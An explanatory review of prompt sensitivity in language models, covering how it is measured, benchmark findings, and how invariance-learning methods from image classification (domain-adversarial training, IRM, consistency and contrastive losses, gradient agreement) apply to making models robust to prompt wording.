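# Lessons from invariant representation learning for language model prompt robustness

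## Prompt sensitivity and the meanings of invariance

Prompt sensitivity is the dependence of a language model's answers on features of a request that ought not to matter, such as its wording, punctuation or layout. Take the film review "The plot drags, but I would gladly watch it again", whose label is *positive*, and three ways of putting it to a model:

- Review: [text] Is this review positive or negative?
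- [text] Did the critic like the film? Reply "positive" or "negative".
- TEXT:: [text] || SENTIMENT (positive/negative)::

The three requests are prompt variants because they should all receive the same answer. The fixed wording and layout around the review is a template. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) treats a template as a function that turns a raw input and its label into an instruction and an expected response. Two templates are label-consistent if they give every example the same expected response. A fourth template with the question "Is this review negative?" would not be label-consistent with the other three, because the correct reply would change to "no".

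A model maps each prompt x to a vector of internal activations, its representation Φ(x), and computes its answer from that vector. The three prompts above will generally have three different representations. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes average loss over the training data and has no term that rewards invariance. If the third template is rare in those data, a model can reach a low average loss and still do badly on that template.

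Image classifiers had the same problem earlier. A classifier trained on scans from some hospitals may fail on scans from another, whose machines produce a different contrast. Researchers in that field call each source of data with its own distribution an environment, or domain, and they call data from an environment absent from training out-of-distribution. Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025) compare prompt format to image style, such as colour or background, in *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*. Treating each template as an environment in the technical sense is a further inference. The analogy is also limited because anyone can put the same review in every template, whereas the same patient seldom has scans at every hospital.

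### Four requirements with one name

"Invariance" refers to at least four different requirements. Below, e is the environment (here, the template), y is the label, and t is the change from one template to another.

- **Matched distributions:** P(Φ(x) | e) is the same for every e. Taken together, the vectors of all reviews form the same cloud under each template.
- **Matched distributions within each label:** P(Φ(x) | y, e) is the same for every e. The positive reviews form the same cloud under each template, and so do the negative ones.
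- **One best classifier:** E[y | Φ(x), e] is the same for every e. A given vector carries the same probability of a positive label whichever template produced it.
- **Matched pairs:** Φ(x) = Φ(t(x)) for each x. Every single review keeps its vector when the template changes. A weaker form asks only for the same output.

Domain-adversarial training pursues matched distributions, invariant risk minimization pursues one best classifier, and augmentation consistency pursues matched pairs; the next section explains all three.

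A representation can have the same distribution under two templates and still fail the other invariance requirements. Suppose review A is positive, review B is negative, and the representation Φ is a single number. Under the first template, Φ(A) = +1 and Φ(B) = −1. Under the second, Φ(A) = −1 and Φ(B) = +1. The distributions match exactly because each template yields one +1 and one −1, but each review's representation changes. A classifier that labels values above zero as positive gets both reviews right under the first template and both wrong under the second. The distributions within each label also differ, and no single classifier is best under both templates, because +1 means "positive" under the first and "negative" under the second.

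Suppose that both reviews are positive and swap places in the same way. The distributions match within the label and the best classifier is the same under both templates, but the matched pairs still differ. This failure doesn't harm the sentiment task, but it could harm another task that uses the same vector, such as identifying which film the review is about.

Matched pairs do imply the other three requirements if every review appears under both templates with the same label, because the two environments then contain exactly the same vectors with the same labels. None of the four requirements guarantees a useful model, since a representation that maps every prompt to the same vector has perfectly matched pairs but contains no information about the review.

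### Measures of sensitivity

The most common measure is spread, which Ngweta and colleagues compute as accuracy under the best template minus accuracy under the worst. Spread is easy to interpret, but adding templates can increase it and never reduce it, so two spreads are comparable only if they come from similar sets of templates. Spread can also hide changes in individual answers because it compares averages. If a model answers question A correctly and question B incorrectly under one template, and the reverse under another, accuracy is 50% under both and the spread is zero, even though both answers changed in correctness.

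Variance per example catches this. For example j under k templates, with scores s and their mean s̄,

v_j = (1/k) Σ_l (s_jl − s̄_j)².

In the case just given, each review scores 1 once and 0 once, so v = 0.25, the maximum for right-or-wrong scoring. A model has zero variance even if it is wrong under every template, so Sadrieh also reports the variance over only "solvable" examples, which the model gets right under at least one template. He compares the gap between the best and worst template for a whole dataset with the average gap for single examples. The dataset gap cannot exceed the average example gap, because a maximum of averages cannot exceed the average of maxima. Across his eleven test datasets, an average of 54% of the example-level gap was not explained by a fixed ranking of templates. His models were all fine-tuned, some of them for robustness, so this percentage may not hold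 for models as released by their developers.

*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of questions a model solves in all four formats (multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open form) by the number it solves in at least one. Before the paper's fine-tuning, GLM4-9B solved 12.08% of questions in all four. Changing the format is a harsher test than rewording because it changes the form of the answer as well as the question.

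A third family of measures compares output probabilities rather than answers. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 under one template and 0.55 under another, the answer stays the same but its margin nearly disappears. The usual statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS(p‖q) = ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), where p and q are the two output distributions, m is their average and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero exactly when p and q are equal. Sadrieh warns that the score can overstate consistency on long answers when an evaluator feeds the model the reference answer word by word and compares the predictions at each step. The correct prefix makes the predictions under different prompts more similar, even when the answers the model writes freely diverge.

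### How sensitive current models are

Sclar and colleagues (2024) reported a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent prompt formats, but they tested an earlier generation of models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent measurement in *Brittlebench*. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in four ways: they introduced typos and spacing errors; padded the questions with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks; added material such as personas or emotional phrases; and paraphrased the questions. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from the clean prompt to the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

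| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing, which is closest to what most people mean by a prompt variant, lowers accuracy by less than a point for most of these models. The exception is GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by tidying them. The typo column reflects heavy noise, since the default setting alters each word with probability one half. Step-by-step reasoning helped little. In a separate test of Claude Opus 4.5 on the most damaging word-level alterations, it reduced the accuracy loss from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

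Romanou and colleagues also split the total variance in correctness into a part due to differences in difficulty between questions and a part due to changes within a question, which is the variance for each question averaged over all questions. The second part is roughly half of the total in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Even a few inconsistent questions can produce shares this large. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the total variance is 0.09, and the second part would be a quarter of that if the model answered 9 questions in 100 correctly under half the variants and incorrectly under the other half. Each prompt ran only once, so the second part also includes any randomness in the model's own output, and the paper treats it as an upper bound.

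Accuracy varies much more when prompts are few-shot, meaning that they contain solved examples before the question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters as the separator between examples and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, the spread was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.59% with "@" and 32.97% with "?". Its mean over all the separators was 69.30% with a standard deviation of 8.80, so the worst case was far below the typical one. All three models date from 2024.

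Whether prompt sensitivity changes the ranking of models depends on how close their scores are. In *Brittlebench*, a single prompt alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased about 53,000 questions five times each and found that scores fell but the ranking of 34 models stayed fairly stable. Those models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so it would take large changes in their scores to reorder them substantially.

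Some studies find almost no prompt sensitivity. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 LSAT questions with no added prompt, with an expert persona and with a constrained format, and no model's accuracy differed significantly between the three conditions. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points between any two conditions. But the frontier models scored 97 to 99%, so the prompt had little room to affect their accuracy, and the smaller models' results varied too much to establish that the conditions were equivalent.

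Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) report the same link between high scores and stability in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. Across 12,000 instructions with eleven versions each, instructions with higher average scores tended to have smaller standard deviations (R² = 0.70). Part of this link is probably mechanical, since an instruction that averages near the top of a 100-point scale cannot vary much. Some versions also add ambiguity or irrelevant background, so they are not strictly equivalent.

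Evidence is limited for the newest models. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests how structurally novel a model's open-ended output is, tried six wordings of its prompt, with only ten responses per wording. Mean scores ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra and from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5. These results show that wording still affects the output of such models, but they do not measure accuracy, because the task has no correct answer.

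### Flaw in the model or artifact of scoring

Suppose a model answers the second template at the head of this section with "The critic enjoyed it". A program that searches the reply for the word "positive" would mark it wrong, although a human reader would mark it right. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring errors like this one. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates and scored the answers in two ways. The first used fixed rules, either matching text or comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the listed options. In the second, another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

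On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the fixed rules ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates. The standard deviation was 0.28 under the fixed rules and 0.005 under the judge. The paper also reports a range of 0.17 under the judge, which is impossible with a standard deviation that small over twelve templates. For four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with the fixed rules to 0.92 with the judge. On the MATH benchmark, where the fixed rules recognize equivalent expressions, the two methods agreed, so a careful rule can do as well as a judge.

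*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports part of this case. It scores each multiple-choice option by its most probable paraphrase instead of its printed wording, and the gaps it attributes to surface form shrink by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the ARC benchmarks.

However, the human check in *Flaw or Artifact?* limits its conclusion. Annotators read one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. So for about a quarter of the questions, the template affected whether human readers judged the answer correct. The models always chose the most probable next token, which rules out random sampling as the cause. Averages can stay stable while individual answers change because gains on some questions offset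 losses on others, as in the example of the two swapped reviews. Hua and colleagues have a strong case about spread and rankings but a weaker one about individual answers.

Fixed rules can also err in the opposite direction. Sadrieh points out that a scorer that only compares the probabilities of listed options will count an answer as correct as long as the right option stays marginally ahead, even if the model's written reply changes its form or ignores the instruction. Format errors also matter in use, because software that expects the single word "positive" breaks on "The critic enjoyed it".

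Model judges can also be sensitive to how their prompts are worded. Hua and colleagues replaced their judge with a different model and got nearly the same results, but that does not test the wording of the judge's instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) varied that wording and found that no version was consistently best across datasets. *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a judge may give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so experimenters have to measure that noise before attributing a change in verdict to a paraphrase.

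Whether a training loss that forces representations together can help depends on the source of the variation. If a model's answers to different versions of a prompt already agree in meaning and only the scorer treats them differently, a better scorer solves the problem and the loss is unnecessary. The loss could help on questions where a human reader would judge the answers to some versions correct and to others wrong.

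## How invariance training works, from images to prompts

Most of the methods below add a term to the ordinary training loss. For classifiers and language models, that loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Training reduces the loss using its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each weight increases. Some newer methods change how training combines the gradients from different environments instead of adding a term.

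### Domain-adversarial training

Labels often exist for one domain but not another. A company may have thousands of film reviews labeled positive or negative, but only unlabeled book reviews. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) addressed this by training features that predict the label in the first domain but don't indicate which domain an input came from.

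Their network has three parts. A feature network computes Φ(x). A label classifier predicts the label from Φ(x), and a domain classifier predicts from the same vector whether x came from the source domain, which has labels, or from the target domain, which has none. Write L_y for the label loss on the source data and L_d for the domain loss on data from both domains. The objective is

E = L_y − λ L_d.

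The feature network and the label classifier minimize E. The domain classifier maximizes it, which for that part simply means predicting the domain as well as it can. The number λ sets how much label accuracy the training will trade for features that reveal less about the domain. One training step runs as follows:

1. The feature network computes Φ(x) for a batch from both domains.
2. The label classifier changes its weights to reduce L_y on the source examples.
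3. The domain classifier changes its weights to reduce L_d on all the examples.
4. The feature network moves to reduce L_y and, at the same time, to increase L_d.

Standard software reduces every loss it receives, so the last step needs a trick. Ganin and colleagues insert a gradient reversal layer between the feature network and the domain classifier. The layer passes Φ(x) forward unchanged, but when the software computes gradients from the output back towards the input, the layer multiplies them by −1. The domain loss therefore changes the feature network in exactly the opposite direction to the one that would help the domain classifier. In an earlier version, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer multiplies by −λ instead, so λ affects only the feature network. The later version puts λ in the loss, so it also scales the domain classifier's own updates.

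Suppose Φ(x) consists of two numbers, one that follows sentiment and another that is high for films and low for books. The domain classifier will rely on the second number. Updating Φ with the classifier's gradient would widen the gap between films and books, so training reverses the gradient to narrow it. The effect of the reversed gradient fades once the domain classifier does no better than chance. Ganin and colleagues convert the classifier's error rate ε into a distance between the domains, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 2 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses between two domains. A low distance can also mean that the classifier was too weak to detect a real difference.

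DANN's domain classifier does not receive the labels, so DANN only encourages the distribution of Φ(x) to match across domains. On the previous section's two swapped reviews, one positive and one negative, the classifier would do no better than chance, even though the same features correspond to opposite labels under the two templates. Giving the classifier the label along with Φ(x) would encourage the distributions to match within each label, but this would require labels in every domain.

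Ganin and colleagues also applied the method to text, with product types as the domains. A developer could extend it to prompt wording by treating each template as a domain, though this is an inference from the original method and does not describe an existing system. The developer would put reviews into k templates and train a k-way classifier to predict the template from the language model's internal state at some layer. The reversed gradient would then make the template harder to recover from that state.

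This design is harder to apply to current language models, which are transformers. They keep a separate state for every token and let each token draw on the states of earlier ones, so if training removes the template from the last token's state, later layers can still recover it from earlier tokens. Another difficulty is that the theoretical guarantee, as Ganin and colleagues note, requires a domain classifier at least as flexible as the label classifier. In a language model, all the layers above the point where the domain classifier is attached act as the label classifier, so a domain classifier attached halfway up would have to be about as flexible as the upper half of the model. A linear classifier would meet this requirement only at the very top.

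The model also sometimes needs to know which template it was given. If one prompt asks for "positive" or "negative" and another asks for "yes" or "no", a model without that information cannot choose the right form of reply, so the templates would all have to ask for the same labels. Even then, DANN would not use the fact that the same review can appear under every template. It would be more useful for prompts that real users wrote, for which a developer has neither correct answers nor matched versions.

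There is no established study of domain-adversarial training for robustness to prompt wording. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) group existing training methods into data construction, consistency regularization and contrastive alignment, none of which is domain-adversarial. Their grouping is not exhaustive, so an isolated attempt may exist. They also mention GANPrompt, but it uses an adversarial network for a different purpose, to generate varied prompts for training.

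*Domain-Invariant Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Khoee, Yu and Feldt, 2026) aims to learn one prompt that works for every style of image. These styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, are the "domains". The model is CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as class names. The "prompt" is a set of 16 numerical vectors, not written words, that are adjusted during training and placed before the class name. For each image, one pass predicts the class and another predicts the style, with gradient reversal on the second. The term "domain-invariant prompt learning" can mislead here because the method does not test whether a person can rephrase a question and get the same answer.

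### Invariant risk minimization

Matching feature distributions across environments is the wrong goal when the underlying cases really differ. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, a good measure of illness should have a different distribution in each. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) instead asks that a feature have the same relationship to the label in every environment.

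One example uses pictures of cows from two environments. Green pasture appears in 80% of the pictures from one environment and 90% from the other. A model trained in the ordinary way on the pooled pictures can learn to treat green as a sign of a cow. But the strength of that link varies between the environments, which suggests that it isn't a stable property of cows. Shuffling all the pictures together removes this evidence.

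A numerical example in the same paper makes the point precisely. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y in turn causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

X₁ also has variance σ², which is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. A regression of Y on both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, while X₁ gets 0.09 and 0.05. A regression on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of exactly 1 in both. Ordinary training relies heavily on X₂ because it predicts Y well in these data, and the model fails as soon as something else starts to determine X₂. Matching distributions across environments would not help, because X₁, the useful variable, has a different variance in each.

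Invariant risk minimization (IRM) writes the aim as a constrained problem. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e, and let w be the classifier that turns Φ(x) into a prediction:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
subject to: for every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ gives a lower R_e than w.

For squared error and cross-entropy this amounts to the "one best classifier" requirement, applied to every vector that more than one environment can produce.

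Solving the problem directly takes a lot of computation, because every candidate Φ requires a search for the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show why a simpler method, penalizing the distance between w and each environment's own best classifier, fails. Suppose that Φ leaves X₁ unchanged and multiplies X₂ by a small number c. As c shrinks, the best classifier's coefficient on X₂ must grow without limit to compensate, so the penalty grows as Φ gets closer to ignoring X₂. The penalty drops to zero only when c is exactly zero, so gradient descent cannot follow it to its minimum.

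Their practical version, IRMv1, avoids the search:

minimize Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} R_e(w·Φ)‖² ] over Φ.

Here Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number, fixed at 1 throughout training, that multiplies it. The penalty is the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to w. If the loss in hospital A would fall when all predictions grow by 10%, while the loss in hospital B would fall when they shrink, the gradient is nonzero in both and the penalty is positive. Fixing w restricts the model little in principle, because Φ can do any rescaling itself. For example, doubling Φ and halving w leaves every prediction the same. Fixing w also prevents training from making the penalty vanish by shrinking Φ and enlarging w without changing the predictions.

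Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a one-number check like this is enough to identify an invariant predictor for linear models with convex losses. For a deep network, the check tests only the overall scale of the predictions.

The penalty's effect with templates as environments is again an inference. A language model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by w is the same as changing the temperature, which controls how concentrated the model's choices are. IRMv1 would thus require that no template benefit from a different temperature.

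Suppose a model always assigns 88% probability to the label it predicts, positive or negative. Under template A it is right 88% of the time, so its confidence is correct on average and the gradient with respect to w is zero. Under template B it is right only 60% of the time. The gradient is then about 0.56, and the template adds its square, 0.31, to the penalty before weighting by λ. Training could remove this penalty by raising accuracy under B to 88%. It could also lower the model's confidence under B to 60%, which would leave the 28-point accuracy gap in place. Having one best classifier for all templates means that a given level of confidence is equally trustworthy under each. Only the ordinary loss term favors higher accuracy, so accuracy could still vary widely between templates even if the penalty were zero.

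### From a penalty to turn-taking

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) replaces the penalty with a training schedule. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model's prediction is the average of their outputs. Training updates the classifiers one at a time, each in the direction that lowers the averaged prediction's loss on its own environment's data.

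The procedure has reached a Nash equilibrium when no environment can reduce its own loss by changing only its own classifier. The average of the classifiers is then the best classifier for every environment, because each environment can move the average to any classifier by changing its own enough. If an environment still can't reduce its loss, the average must already be the best for its data. This argument requires classifiers that can be added together and multiplied by any number, as linear classifiers can. It does not establish whether a given training run will reach an equilibrium.

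Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, brought this scheme to language models. They used distilBERT and RoBERTa, two small models that predict hidden words in a text. The main body of the network serves as the shared representation. On top of it sit several heads, the final layers that convert an internal state into scores for every word in the vocabulary, with one head per environment. With n environments the prediction is

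softmax( (1/n) Σ_e w_e(Φ(x)) ),

where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities. For a batch from environment i, the model computes its prediction with all n heads, and the update then changes only the shared body and head i. Ahuja and colleagues had updated the shared part only from time to time, but Peyrard and colleagues found it more stable to update it at every turn.

Their environments are sources or versions of text, not prompt templates, but one experiment comes close to testing format. They trained models on 120,000 Wikipedia articles, half as clean text and half as full web pages with all the HTML code, and then tested them on clean text. Turn-taking gave better predictions than ordinary training. It also did better than a control that had the same averaged heads but updated all of them on every batch, so the schedule itself contributed to the gain. The experiment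 shows that a model can learn to ignore one kind of clutter, but it doesn't test whether a model can handle an unfamiliar format, because clean text was one of the two training environments.

A version for prompts would give each template its own head, which would make the model much larger. A model with 8 billion parameters commonly has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, so one head has about 524 million weights and ten would have over 5 billion. It is also unclear what would count as the same template across tasks. In Sadrieh and Štefánik's training data, each dataset comes with its own 4 to 12 usable templates, so "template 3" for film reviews is unrelated to "template 3" for news summaries. Someone would have to choose broader classes to serve as the environments, such as questions, commands and fill-in-the-blank forms.

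### Augmentation consistency

Both DANN and IRM work with separate collections of data and never ask whether two inputs belong together. Augmentation consistency starts from pairs. Take an image x and a transformed copy t(x), such as a crop, a rotation or a version with different colours, and assume that the change leaves the correct answer as it was. Ordinary augmentation adds t(x) to the training data with the label of x. A consistency loss also compares the two outputs with each other:

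L = CE(f(x), y) + λ D(f(x), f(t(x))).

CE is the cross-entropy, f(x) is the model's output distribution and D measures how far apart two distributions are. The second term doesn't involve the label y, so it can also use unlabelled images. A model trained on this term alone could trivially minimise it by giving the same output for every image. The cross-entropy term prevents this because a constant output cannot fit the labels.

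Contrastive losses prevent it in another way. They compare representations instead of outputs, and they include examples that ought to be different. For an image with representation h, a transformed copy h⁺ and several other images h⁻, a common form is

L_ctr = −log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ) ) ].

The similarity "sim" is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The loss is small when h is much closer to its own copy than to the other images. The temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. With τ = 0.05, a similarity of 0.9 to the copy and of 0.8 and 0.7 to two other images gives a loss of 0.14. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.8 raises the loss to 2.14. If all the images have the same representation, every similarity is equal and the loss is log 3, or about 1.10, so a collapse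 does not minimize the loss.

This family applies to prompts more directly than the other image methods do, because changing the template should leave the answer unchanged and software can make that change to any example. The assumption that the answer stays the same needs checking in both fields, since a rotation can turn a 6 into a 9 and a paraphrase can drop a "not".

### Multi-template fine-tuning

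Multi-template fine-tuning is the counterpart of plain augmentation. It presents each task under several templates and keeps the ordinary cross-entropy loss. This loss doesn't compare prompt variants with each other, but if the templates are label-consistent, all variants of an example have the same target, so a model that fits every target perfectly will give the same answer to all of them.

The developer still has to decide which prompts go into a batch, the set of examples that contribute to one update. Sadrieh compares four schedules. Take a dataset with eight templates and a batch of 32 prompts:

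- Under *single*, every batch contains 32 reviews under one template, and the other seven never appear.
- Under *all shuffled*, each batch is a random mixture of reviews and templates.
- Under *one at a time*, a batch contains 32 reviews under one template, and later batches repeat the same 32 reviews under each of the others.
- Under *all in one batch*, a batch contains only four reviews, each under all eight templates.

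The last two schedules show the model the same prompts by the end of training. They differ in whether each update uses one template or eight, and in how many different reviews it uses. PPCL and the gradient methods described later depend on the last schedule, because they can only compare variants in the same batch.

### Prompt perturbation consistency learning

In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) added a consistency loss to the fine-tuning of language models for voice assistants. Given the request "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to name the intent (*set alarm*) and mark the words that give the time and the date. They altered such requests with synonyms, paraphrases, and oronyms (words that sound alike but mean something else). Oronyms imitate speech recognition errors. They change the literal meaning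 of the text, but the user still wants the same thing, so the label stays the same. All three kinds of alteration change the user's request and leave the instruction around it fixed.

PPCL has two cross-entropy terms and a divergence:

L = λ₁ CE(ŷ_c, y) + λ₂ CE(ŷ_p, y) + λ₃ L_JS.

Here ŷ_c is the model's output for the clean request, ŷ_p is its output for the perturbed one, and y is the correct response. L_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two outputs. For synonyms and oronyms, Qiang and colleagues compute it at each position in the response and take the average. Paraphrases can lead to sequences of different lengths, whose positions don't correspond, so for paraphrases they average each output's distributions over all positions and then compute one divergence.

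Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the clean request and 0.55 for the perturbed one, and that "positive" is correct. The two cross-entropies are 0.05 and 0.60, and the divergence is 0.12. Training can reduce the divergence by raising the lower probability or by lowering the higher one. If the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.05 in both cases, the divergence would be zero even though both answers were wrong, and only the cross-entropy terms would penalize the error.

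Averaging over positions also discards word order. If the model predicts "New" and then "York" under one prompt, and "York" and then "New" under another, the two averaged distributions are the same, so the divergence is zero. This problem doesn't arise for one-word labels.

Sadrieh had to adapt the loss to templates, since no template is the clean original of the others. He treats them all alike and averages the divergence over every pair, or 28 pairs for eight templates. He uses the averaged form throughout and computes it along the reference answer, so the term does not compare the replies the model would write on its own.

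*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), a related method, trains a model to treat several variants of a prompt alike without labelled answers. Sadrieh places it among the methods that use the model's own predictions as labels. The method is attractive because unlabelled prompts are plentiful. But if most variants of a prompt lead to the same wrong answer, training the model to agree with the majority would make the error more consistent.

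### Contrastive instruction tuning

CoIN applies the contrastive loss to prompts. In the form that Sadrieh gives, each group contains four prompts with their answers. Using the film reviews, a group might look like this:

| Role | Review | Template | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | A | 1 | positive |
| Positive pair | A | 2 | positive |
| Negative | B | 1 | negative |
| Negative | B | 3 | negative |

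The loss pulls the anchor towards the same review under another template and pushes it away from review B. The third row matters most because it shares the anchor's template, so its text may resemble the anchor's more than the second row's does. A representation that follows surface wording would then group the anchor with the wrong review. The loss uses cosine similarity, so it compares the directions of the vectors but not their lengths. It requires equivalent prompts to be more similar to each other than to the negatives, but it doesn't require their vectors to be equal.

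Sadrieh and Štefánik use a temperature of 0.05 and multiply the contrastive loss by 1,000, as in the original CoIN. Sadrieh adds that a cap keeps the weighted term from exceeding the cross-entropy. Without the cap, a contrastive loss of 0.14 would become 140 after weighting and dominate the total loss.

The most important choice is the readout position, the token at which the method measures the model's internal state. CoIN reads it at the last token of the answer, when the model has already received the answer as input. Since the negatives always have a different answer from the anchor, a representation that encoded only the answer could satisfy the loss. Sadrieh therefore also tries reading the state at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins, where the model has to infer from the review which prompts belong together.

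CoIN also has the strictest data requirements. Each group needs three label-consistent templates, and ten of the 48 training datasets in Sadrieh and Štefánik's comparison have fewer, so CoIN is not trained on them.

### Gradient agreement

The last family, gradient-agreement methods, leaves the loss unchanged and works on the updates. Each environment or template yields its own gradient. If the gradients agree on which way to change a weight, that change helps in every environment, but if they conflict, it helps some and harms others. Gradient-agreement methods compare the gradients for all trainable weights at every step, whereas IRMv1 uses each environment's gradient with respect to only one fixed number and aims for that gradient to be zero at the end of training.

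Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, train a small model on worked solutions from a larger one. They had GPT-4.5 extract the logical structure of a problem and rewrite it as four problems, in mathematics, medicine, law and science. For each weight they compute the mean ḡ of the four gradients and their variance V, and then the update

ḡ · exp(−τV), with τ = 0.5.

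If the four gradients are all 1, the variance is zero and the update is 1. If they are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the mean is still 1, but the variance is 4 and the update falls to 0.14. The authors think weights with such conflicting gradients carry shortcuts specific to one subject.

The mask depends on the absolute size of the gradients. If every gradient in the example were a thousand times smaller, the variance would be a million times smaller and the mask would be practically 1. The same value of τ, such as 0.5, can therefore have different effects in different models unless their gradients have a comparable scale.

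Cheng and colleagues use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a correction as the product of two thin matrices. A conflict can be spread over both matrices, making it hard to detect in either one. The method therefore reconstructs the gradient for the full weight matrix, applies the mask there, and projects the result back into two thin matrices. Each pass through the data takes about twice as long as in ordinary LoRA training.

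The four versions of a problem differ in subject as well as wording. Their answers also differ and use different vocabularies, so invariance across them is a more ambitious goal than robustness to prompts, and some of the disagreement between gradients may reflect real differences between medicine and law. If the versions differed in prompt template instead of subject, the answers would be the same and the disagreement would be easier to interpret. This application to templates is an inference.

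Sadrieh developed two methods specifically for templates, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE. Both take their operations from model merging, a technique that combines several separately trained models into one. For every template, the method computes a gradient on the same examples. Prompt-TIES then proceeds in three steps:

1. It keeps the largest entries of each template's gradient, up to a chosen percentage, and sets the rest to zero.
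2. For each weight it adds up the remaining entries and takes the sign of the sum. This is the elected sign.
3. It averages only the entries that have the elected sign and ignores the others.

Prompt-DARE replaces the first step with random deletion. It drops each entry with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, so that each template's gradient stays the same on average. The vote on signs is unchanged.

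Suppose that the gradients of one weight under four templates are 0.6, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.1, and that the trimming step removes none of them. Ordinary training uses their mean, 0.2. The elected sign is positive, so Prompt-TIES averages only 0.6 and 0.5 and uses 0.55. The mask of Cheng and colleagues would give 0.19. The mask reduces the update on the premise that disagreement is a warning sign, whereas the sign vote enlarges it on the premise that disagreement is interference that hides a useful common direction. The vote discards the negative gradients of two templates here, and it could discard the same templates' gradients on other weights too.

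The case for voting on signs depends on how often they conflict. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs for 57–64% of the weights, although the gradients as a whole pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. The first figure can make the conflict look larger than it is, because it counts a weight even if only one template's gradient differs in sign, however small that gradient is. If the signs for five templates were chosen by coin toss, the share would be 94%, so the measured gradients agree much more than they would by chance.

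Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE must keep a separate gradient in memory for every template, so Sadrieh splits the weights among several processors. The trimming step then runs separately on each processor's share, so it only approximates a selection over the whole network.

### What each method enforces

The table shows what each method enforces in its standard form. None of them enforces matched distributions within each label. "Pairs" means that the method needs more than one version of the same example.

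| Method | Meaning of invariance | Data it needs | Where its loss applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANN | Matched distributions | Labels in one domain, the domain of every input, no pairs | Domain loss on Φ(x) at a chosen layer |
| IRMv1 | One best classifier, checked only through the scale of the output | Labels and environment for every input, no pairs | Gradient of each environment's loss with respect to a fixed output multiplier |
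| IRM-games | One best classifier | Labels, or hidden words to predict, in every environment; no pairs | Ordinary loss on the averaged output of all heads |
| Multi-template fine-tuning | None directly; matched outputs if the model fits every variant | Labels and several templates per task | Cross-entropy on the answer |
| PPCL | Matched pairs in the weaker form, for outputs | Labels and pairs with the same answer | Output distributions over the answer |
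| CoIN | Matched pairs, as relative similarity of representations | Labels, pairs, and three label-consistent templates per task | Internal state at the last answer token |
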